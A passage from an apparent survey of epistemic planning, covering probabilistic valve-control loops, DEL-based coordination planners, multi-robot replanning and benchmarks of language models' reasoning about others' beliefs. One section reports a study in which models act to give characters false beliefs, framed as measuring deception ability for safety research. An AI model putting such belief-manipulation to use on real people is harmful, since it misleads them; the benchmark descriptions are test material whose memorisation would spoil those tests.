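| 3 | 0.041 | 0.990 | 0.986 |

The first row comes from the one-agent calculation. After a first reading of "open", a second turn changes the weight of "open" from 0.162 to 0.032 and the weight of "closed" from 0.082 to 0.212. The chance of then reading "closed" is 0.032 × 0.1 + 0.212 × 0.9 = 0.194.

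Whatever the valve's position, each round ends the loop with probability at least 0.74, so Anne eventually stops. She needs 1.3 rounds on average.

The loop is less reliable if failures are not independent. In the earlier case, one valve in five has rusted and the others close at the first turn. The numbers for the first round are the same, but further turns achieve nothing. If Anne stops in the second round, her belief in "closed" should be only 0.82, and in the third round only 0.34. On a valve rusted open, the loop would run forever with an exact gauge, but it always stops with the noisy one because the gauge eventually shows "closed" by mistake.

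A better controller stops when Anne's degree of belief reaches 0.95, whatever the last reading was. It also needs a condition for giving up. After two rounds that both end in "open", she should be about 95 per cent sure that the valve has rusted open, so calling a mechanic makes more sense than turning the valve a third time.

### What Bob can conclude when Anne stops

Suppose again that failures are independent, and that Bob cannot see the dial or count the rounds but notices that Anne has stopped. If he shares her starting belief and knows her rule, he can infer that the last reading was "closed". He then believes to degree 0.978 that the valve is closed, and he is certain that Anne believes this to degree at least 0.976. Both belief conditions of the valve goal hold without Anne telling Bob anything.

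This depends on the rule. Suppose Bob sees her stop after one round and thinks there was a one-in-five chance that she would give up after reading "open". Then his probability that she is sure falls to 0.756 / (0.756 + 0.2 × 0.244) = 0.94, just below the threshold. If he might doubt her persistence, the plan should end with her telling him.

### When a looping plan is correct

In 1996 Hector Levesque defined correctness for plans with loops, assuming exact sensors and reliable actions. Such a plan is correct if running it from every situation the agent initially considers possible ends with the goal true. His standard example is chopping down a tree of unknown thickness. No fixed number of chops is guaranteed to be right, but the agent can always succeed by chopping, looking, and repeating until the tree is down.

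*On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) extends this definition to noisy actions and sensors, with finite-state controllers as plans. Each control state specifies an action, and the observation that follows determines the next control state. The current state is the controller's only memory, so the valve loop consists of the states *turn*, *read* and *stop*.

For noisy actions with exact sensing, Belle requires only that from each initial situation at least one course of events ends with the goal true. This defines a weak plan, so a controller can qualify even if it usually fails. A separate termination condition requires that the controller can still get to its final state from every point it can reach. The tree loop meets both conditions if a chop fails one time in ten. When the number of situations is finite and the probabilities are fixed, the termination condition implies that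 the controller eventually stops with probability 1.

Success may be impossible from some initial situations. In one of Belle's examples, the tree is wooden with probability 0.8 and otherwise metal, and chopping has no effect on metal. A weaker definition adds up the probabilities of the initial situations from which success is possible, which gives 0.8 in this example. For the valve that may be rusted, with an exact gauge, the total is 0.82.

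When the sensors are noisy too, Belle tracks the agent's belief state instead of the physical situation. A controller is *epistemically correct* if, from each initial situation, sensor readings can lead it to its final state with the agent's beliefs satisfying the goal. For example, the goal could be that Anne is at least 0.95 sure of some fact.

An epistemically correct controller may never stop. Belle proves this with a controller that picks up a saw, chops a thin tree once and stops if the sensor shows "down". If the sensor shows "up", the controller enters an endless loop. It counts as epistemically correct because the intended actions lead to the goal, but the pick-up can fail unnoticed, and then the controller runs for ever. Termination therefore needs a separate check. Belle's paper gives definitions to check against, but only for a single agent, and it offers no efficient method for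 finding controllers.

### Fixed sequences with a target probability

If Anne has no gauge, she needs a conformant plan, a fixed sequence of actions that works without observations. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2016) expresses this problem in a simple form of DEL and reduces both verifying and finding a plan to checking whether a formula is true in a model. For formulas without iteration, this check is PSPACE-complete. If the valve may stick, there is no conformant plan in this strict sense, because every turn in the sequence might fail.

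Li, Kooi and Wang (2019), in *A dynamic epistemic framework for reasoning about conformant probabilistic plans*, added probabilities. The plan is still a fixed sequence of actions, but it only has to reach the goal with at least a chosen probability. After n turns, Anne's valve is still open with probability 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ, so closing it with probability at least 0.95 takes two turns, and at least 0.99 takes three. Their logic covers one agent and tracks its degrees of belief through the plan, and the goal can include conditions on those degrees.

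### Planning alone with a shared goal

In a decentralised POMDP, a designer gives every agent its policy in advance. In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017), Engesser, Bolander and colleagues study agents that share a goal but have never agreed on a plan. Each agent plans for the whole group. Before including another agent's action, it checks that the other agent will know, from its own viewpoint, that the action is possible and that the rest of the plan will work.

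Their main example uses a key under a doormat, but the valve can replace the key. Suppose Anne knows that the valve is closed, while Bob, in the next room, doesn't know whether it is open or closed. Only Bob can start the pump. The goal is to have the pump running and the valve closed.

"Bob starts the pump" is a complete plan from Anne's viewpoint, since the valve is closed in the only world she considers possible. But Bob has to carry it out, so she marks every world that he considers possible. The valve is open in one of them, so he cannot know that the plan will work, and Anne should not expect him to act.

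"Anne tells Bob that the valve is closed, then Bob starts the pump" passes the test. Her announcement removes the world with the open valve, so when she shifts to his viewpoint, starting the pump achieves the goal in every world that is left. In symbols, where K means "knows" and ((a))φ means "a is possible, and φ holds after it", the condition is

```
K_Anne ((tell)) K_Bob ((start)) goal
```

Once Bob knows that the valve is closed, he can work out for himself that he should start the pump, so Anne never has to ask him.

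Some agents may be unable to find the plan at the start. In another example, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only hand it to agent 2, and only agent 1 knows who the letter is for. Agent 1 can plan both handovers. Agent 2 can't confirm the second handover until it reads the envelope, unless it prepares a branching policy that covers both possible addressees.

Engesser and colleagues tested their planner on random networks of agents passing letters. With 50 agents, the planner took 5 seconds on average to find a fixed sequence of actions. In a harder version, each agent who gets the letter can check only whether it is the addressee. The policy must then cover the possibility that the letter visits every agent, and the planner took 39 seconds with 30 agents.

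A planner can find such policies by searching a graph of "or" nodes, where it needs one action that works, and "and" nodes, where it needs a way to continue from every outcome the acting agent considers possible. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner of this type and ran it on Pepper, a humanoid robot. In one task, a robot and a person each look for a cube in four boxes, but each can reach only two of them. The robot's policy is to look into its boxes and say so if it finds the person's cube, but to say nothing if it finds any other cube.

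They also require the goal's achievement to be common knowledge when the agents finish. Otherwise an agent may keep working after another has succeeded. For example, a robot helping someone look for their glasses might keep searching after the person has found them, then announce that the glasses are in the person's hands.

The policies from this search contain no cycles, so the planner cannot return "turn the valve until it closes". Engesser and Miller (2020), in *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning*, made implicit coordination decidable by excluding actions that can increase an agent's uncertainty. This also rules out a turn of the valve that may fail without Anne noticing. A builder could replace "knows that it will work" with "is 95 per cent sure that it will work", but the risk of failure grows with each step, and three such steps with independent failures all succeed only 86 per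 cent of the time.

### Waiting for each other for ever

Suppose either Anne or Bob can close a valve by turning it, turning it always works, and both see everything. "Anne turns it" and "Bob turns it" are then equally good plans. If Anne adopts the plan in which Bob acts, and Bob adopts the plan in which Anne acts, neither moves. In *Better Eager Than Lazy*, Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018) call this a deadlock, and they call agents lazy if they avoid acting themselves whenever they can.

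Eager agents prefer plans in which they act themselves. This prevents deadlocks but can cause endless conflict. For example, suppose a chess piece starts in the middle of a row of five cells, and the goal is to get it to either end. Agent 1 can only move it left, and agent 2 can only move it right. If they take turns, the piece moves back and forth forever.

The proposed remedy is *optimal eagerness*, in which each agent chooses a plan with the fewest steps in the worst case and prefers its own actions only to break ties. Once agent 1 has moved the piece left, the left end is closer, so agent 2 lets agent 1 continue.

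Whether the agents act also depends on whose viewpoint they use to count steps. Suppose agent 1 thinks the piece is in cell 3 or 4, and agent 2 thinks it is in cell 2 or 3. By agent 1's count, going right takes at most two moves and going left at most three. Agent 2 gets the opposite result, so each waits for the other. Bolander and colleagues therefore count the steps of a plan from the viewpoint of whoever has to act. Both directions then take at most three moves, each agent prefers its own direction, and the first to move breaks the tie.

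They prove that optimally eager agents always reach the goal if they all start with the same information and observe the same things. Without that condition, the agents still never deadlock, but they can conflict endlessly, and no choice of agent types solves every such problem. Suppose both end cells are targets, but agent 1 knows only that the left one is, and agent 2 only that the right one is. Each agent then knows of only one direction that will work. The printed goal formula for this example requires the piece to be at both ends at once, but the discussion treats either end as enough.

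Communication solves some of these problems. In a corridor problem, two robots each know their own destination but not the other's. If the first to arrive can announce its arrival, for example by powering down, both reach their targets. This takes seven moves instead of the five they would need with full information. Bolander and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from each other's moves, since a push to the left is a sign of a target on the left.

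Chance can also help. If the two agents with the chess piece move in random order, the piece reaches an end after four moves on average. The definition of success does not count this eventual success, because it requires every possible run to succeed.

### Robots that lose contact

Pepper's planner assumed that the robot's sensor readings were correct. Lauren Bramblett and Nicola Bezzo's group at the University of Virginia has used epistemic planning for robots that break down or measure one another inaccurately.

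Bramblett, Miloradović and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Online Epistemic Replanning of Multi-Robot Missions*, consider robots that can communicate only at close range. A central planner first divides the tasks and chooses routes on which the robots sometimes meet. While they are apart, each robot tracks a few guesses about where every other robot is, and a few about where the others think it is. The simulations used three guesses per robot, corresponding to 100, 80 and 60 per cent of full speed. A damaged robot that can still move follows one of the guesses about itself, so its teammates know where to look.

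If a robot is not where a teammate expects it, the teammate gets new tasks of telling others and finding the missing robot. Robots in contact bid for the outstanding tasks, and each then plans its route by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each option by simulating random continuations.

The simulations used teams of two to five robots, in areas from 30 × 30 metres with 10 tasks to 150 × 150 metres with 50. Robots could communicate within 5 metres of each other, and one or two of them failed or slowed down at random. In the baseline, the robots took the shortest routes and went back to search only when a teammate did not arrive at the end. The new method did better in every scenario, although its initial plan could be up to 30 per cent longer. Its advantage was greater with two faults than with one, and smaller in larger teams. The baseline lacked both the planned meetings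 and the epistemic replanning, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

*Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) describes how robots can coordinate without communicating. Each robot observes how the others move and estimates which robot is heading for which task. It chooses its own movements by active inference, which favours actions expected to reduce uncertainty and bring about its preferred outcome. A robot may therefore take an exaggerated path to make its destination obvious.

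The study compares a greedy method, one that reasons only about where the other robots are going, and one that also considers what they believe. Some of the simulated robots measured distances and others measured only angles, both with normally distributed errors.

| Simulated task | Robots | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Meet at one of two to five places | 2 to 5 | 50 for each combination of robots and places |
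| Go to a different place each | 2 to 5 | 50 for each team size |
| Complete 20 to 45 tasks between them | 2 to 8 | 150 for each team size |

Reasoning about the others' beliefs gave the highest success rates in the first two tasks, and its lead over the baselines widened as teams grew. In the third task it made little difference for two robots, but it helped teams of four or more finish noticeably sooner.

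The hardware tests of both systems were demonstrations without a baseline, in a space of 4 × 5.5 metres.

| | Replanning, 2024 | Active inference, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | small Crazyflie drones, three in the reported run | wheeled ROSbots, three in one run and four in another |
| Outcome | one drone found two missing teammates and took over the remaining tasks | the robots met at one of two places, and in the other run each took a different task |
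| Positions | from a motion-capture system | from a motion-capture system |
| Deepest belief | where others think I am | where others think a robot is going |

Cameras around the room supplied the positions, so these runs provide little evidence of how the methods cope with the robots' own noisy sensors. The team that mixed flying and driving robots was only simulated.

The 2025 paper calls its reasoning third-order, but its orders differ from modal depth. It defines second-order beliefs as beliefs about what others believe about oneself, and third-order beliefs as beliefs about what others believe about each other. "Robot 1 believes that robot 2 believes that robot 3 is going to the door" has only two nested belief operators, the same depth as in the replanning work.

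Bramblett and colleagues also offer a proof that higher-order reasoning makes beliefs less variable, because errors average out over the viewpoints considered. But each robot works out these viewpoints from its own measurements, so one bad measurement affects them all. Anne likewise learns nothing more about the valve by imagining what Bob would conclude from her reading, but thinking about his viewpoint helps her choose an action that he will understand.

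## Using language models to plan for other agents' beliefs

Every planner described so far needs someone to write a formal description of the task. A language model can start from plain text, such as "Bob left the room before Anne closed the valve". It can help with epistemic planning in three ways:

- It can answer questions about nested beliefs, such as what Bob thinks Anne believes.
- It can choose actions that give other agents particular beliefs.
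- It can write a formal task for a planner to solve.

A model that does one of these well may do another badly, so a builder has to test the one they need.

### Remembered puzzles and reasoning

Textbook puzzles make poor tests because a model may have read the solutions. In *MindGames* (2023), Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould therefore generated new text questions from DEL problems. In *Beyond Memorization* (2026), Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund went further by varying the familiarity of the story separately from the difficulty of the reasoning.

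They began with the muddy children puzzle, in which each child sees all the others but not themselves. The father announces that at least q children are muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy. If k children are muddy, those children first know it in round k − q + 1, so a model can answer by applying this formula. In a harder version, each child sees only a random selection of the others, and no such formula exists.

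Both versions used three classic stories and four new ones, such as gymnasts waiting to hear who has reached a final. That gave 1,400 puzzles with ten agents each. The model played one agent and had to state its own status in the first round where it could deduce it.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. A perfect score is 1.

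| Model | Formula applies, classic story | Formula applies, new story | No formula, classic story | No formula, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference to the models' results when the formula applied, so they had not just memorised the wording. All four did much worse on the harder puzzles, where the formula did not apply, even though these puzzles are small. The announcement was always that at least eight of the ten had the property, which leaves only 56 possible worlds for a program to check.

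Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46 and 52 per cent even on the ordinary muddy children puzzle. The prompt required the answer before the explanation, so models that don't reason before answering may have had to guess.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the internal components that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, uses to solve false-belief stories. One group of components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The same pattern appeared when the story was about an outdated photograph instead of a person. This suggests that the model uses a general method for handling outdated information, rather than recalling a story or using a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds.

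### Keeping explicit track of beliefs

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, make a model build each person's view of events step by step. Their method, REC-ToM, resembles the justified perspective model, and two of its developers worked on both. Suppose Bob sees that the valve is open and leaves, and Anne then closes it. To find out what Bob thinks Anne believes, REC-ToM goes through these steps:

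1. The model turns each sentence into facts, and a program works out the full state after each event.
2. The model decides which states and events Bob could observe. Where he saw nothing, his earlier belief carries over, so the valve stays open in his version.
3. The model does the same for Anne, but starts from Bob's version of events, in which she sees an open valve.
4. The model reads the answer, "open", from the last state.

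Lei and colleagues tested this on 400 questions from Hi-ToM, a set of stories about moved objects and beliefs nested up to four deep. Each question had 15 possible answers. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Best earlier method | REC-ToM | Gain over the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.75 | 90.25 | 100 | 9.75 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.25 | 92.25 | 98.5 | 6.25 points |
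| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 90.75 | 100 | 9.25 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76 | 83.75 | 99.5 | 15.75 points |

Most of the benefit came from writing down the states. Accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 4 to 11 points without written states, but by at most 1.5 points when the model updated them instead of a program. The gains were smaller, at 4 to 8 points, on FanToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave. The remaining errors on FanToM occurred mainly because the model misjudged who had heard what.

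On Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4, REC-ToM used about 11 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as ordinary reasoning. It also gives each person a single version of events, so it cannot represent Bob being unsure which of two positions a valve is in.

In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead generate many answers and use a second model, the verifier, to select among them. To train the verifier, they generated 20,000 stories, used DEL to compute the correct belief after each sentence, and had GPT-4o-mini reason through the stories. The verifier learned to recognise which of GPT-4o-mini's steps were correct. For each new question, a small model writes up to 1,024 separate lines of reasoning. The verifier scores them, and the system selects the answer with the highest total score.

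| Model | One attempt | With the verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 81.0 | 33.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1 | 60.9 | 24.8 points |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.3 | 60.0 | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.1 | 84.5 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 64.5 | 9.0 points |

These figures are also percentages on Hi-ToM. They compare one attempt with as many as 1,024, but the extra attempts alone do not explain the gains, because a simple majority vote did not improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues also report that "for each instance" they picked the best of four ways to combine the step scores. If they used the correct answers to pick, the reported gains are too high.

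DEL supplies only the training labels. When the system answers a new question, a trained network does the checking, and it can be wrong.

### Giving others beliefs by acting

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs without telling them anything. The model can move characters into and out of rooms, move objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change objects' properties. Characters go wherever the model sends them and see everything that happens in their room except inside containers.

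If the valve were one of the objects, a goal might be that Anne correctly believes it is closed while Bob believes she thinks it is open. The model could open the valve while both watch, send Bob out, and then close it in front of Anne.

The simplest goals concern either a single true or false belief or one character's belief about another's belief. Slater and colleagues wrote 120 goals, each combining up to three of these, and set each goal in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. This gave 600 tasks, of which 440 required at least one false belief. Forty people who had first passed two practice tasks attempted the 600 tasks, with one person attempting each task.

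Each task also had a story in which the goal comes about, with questions about what everyone believes. The last column gives the share of tasks for which the model answered all these questions correctly.

| | True beliefs only, acting | With a false belief, acting | With a false belief, answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% | not tested |
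| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0% | 7.3% |

The two Haiku models' results show that the true-belief tasks demand little, since a model can often succeed by letting every character watch. To create a false belief, the model has to plan what each character will miss.

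Second-order beliefs were no harder than first-order ones for people and the newer models, but combining several goals was harder for people and models alike. GPT-5 succeeded on 60 to 70 per cent of tasks that combined three, four or five goals. Its results also varied more between settings than people's did.

GPT-5's answers to questions about a task were a poor guide to whether it would complete the task. It completed 74 false-belief tasks whose questions it had failed, and failed 62 whose questions it had answered correctly. Slater and colleagues see the higher scores for true beliefs as a good sign for safety, because models may be worse at deceiving than at informing. However, GPT-5 scored only 8 points higher for true beliefs than for false ones.

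### Results from newer models

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on first-order beliefs in two other tasks. In one, the model directs two agents who fetch objects in a house. In the other, five people each know different things about one another's calendars, and the model has to find the best schedule from each person's point of view.

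| Model | House: beliefs correct | House: tasks completed | Calendars: beliefs correct | Calendars: best schedule found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 95.0% | 100% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 92.5% | 97.0% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 55.0% | 96.2% | 88.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 completed almost every household task but often misjudged what agents believed. When an agent had no idea where an object was, the model judged this correctly in only 48 per cent of cases. On calendar tasks, it judged beliefs well but did poorly at completing the tasks.

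The calendar scores are weaker evidence about perspective-taking than they seem, because in 466 of 485 cases the schedule that was best given all the facts was also best from the person's own viewpoint. In the other 19 cases, Gemini found the right schedule every time, Qwen 13 times, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol 10 times each.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on household tasks with private information and a limited number of messages. On the hard half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three of its runs, although the models correctly answered 45 per cent of questions about what others knew. The scores are low partly by design, because the generator of the hard tasks drew 90 per cent of its examples from tasks that earlier models had failed. On the easier half, Gemini-Pro completed 39 per cent of its attempts but correctly answered only 28 per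 cent of the questions.

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar gap for 16 models that process images and text. Telling them how deeply to reason about others did not reliably change their behavior.

### Coordinating without a message

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two language-model players try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. Suppose one is a baker and the other a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "recipe" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what, and the prompt makes this common knowledge:

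- If both know the other's profession, they should pick "recipe", which suits both.
- If only the chemist knows the other's profession, they should pick "bread", because the baker has no reason to think of chemistry.
- If neither knows, they should pick "house", which has nothing to do with either.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew, most of the other models made it in 20 to 30 per cent of games, compared with 6 per cent for random choice. When neither player knew, most made it in 10 to 30 per cent of games if the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and in almost none otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly without that instruction.

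Players often mistakenly treated their own private knowledge as shared. The finding that only the most capable models coordinate well depends largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, since most of the other models were much smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged every player's reasoning, which may have favoured it.

### Writing the task for a planner

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) describes systems in which a language model translates a request into a formal language and a planner finds the plan. This works well for ordinary goals. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 per cent of them correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 per cent.

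No published system seems to translate a plain description into a complete epistemic planning task. Juneja and colleagues come closest, but their system works in the opposite direction, with a coding agent that first writes a PDDL goal with knowledge operators nested up to three deep, then derives the story and each agent's private information from it. Programs check the syntax, the objects and the depth of nesting, and two language models judge the quality. The system uses the knowledge operators only to generate questions for the end of the task, so an agent can complete the task without bringing about any of the knowledge they describe.

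An epistemic translator would also have to state who observes each action, which descriptions often leave out. "Bob was there when Anne checked the gauge" does not specify whether Bob could see the dial. If the translator makes him a full observer, the planner will treat him as learning the valve's position, and a validator such as *plank* would not catch the mistake. If a task needs ten such statements and each independently has a 96 per cent chance of being right, only about two translations in three will be entirely correct.

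### Checking plans against a hidden model

A formal model can also test plans that a language model writes. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) described 50 tasks in plain language, ten of which had no solution, and checked every action against a PDDL version that the models could not see.

The best setup solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan first, but 40 per cent when it acted step by step. An agent acting step by step could have written the full plan first and then carried it out, so the task did not cause the drop. The agents checked the current state before only 7 per cent of their actions, and most of their failures came from attempting an impossible action. Adding a second model call to criticise each action did not help. The systems recognised an unsolvable task in only 8.9 per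 cent of attempts.

The study deliberately used older models, such as GPT-4o, without built-in reasoning, so current models may do much better. Its tasks had one agent, full information and actions that always worked, so it did not test planning for other agents' beliefs.

### Unreliable observations and degrees of belief

Slater, Gabay, Rocca, Yin and their colleagues all used exact observations and marked each answer or outcome right or wrong. Their characters can miss an event but never misread one. In the tasks by Juneja and colleagues, an action may have effects in another room that the agent cannot see, but these follow fixed rules. Characters in the Hi-ToM stories sometimes make false claims, and listeners believe or reject them according to a fixed rule about who left the room first. None of these tests specified an error rate or required a degree of belief as an answer.

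*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proposes a logic in which agents assign weights to the possible histories of calls between them. The logic can represent graded uncertainty, but the paper does not show whether a language model can estimate the weights.

The valve case could provide such a test. In the earlier example, Bob sees Anne turn the valve but doesn't see what her gauge then shows, so he should believe to degree 0.82 that she is sure it is closed. A tester could ask a model for that number instead of a yes or no. A program could generate many such questions and compute the answers with the probabilistic update, much as Wu and colleagues used DEL to label their training stories. The tester could also test planning by having the characters ignore some instructions, so that the model has to check whether Bob really left before it closes the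 valve.
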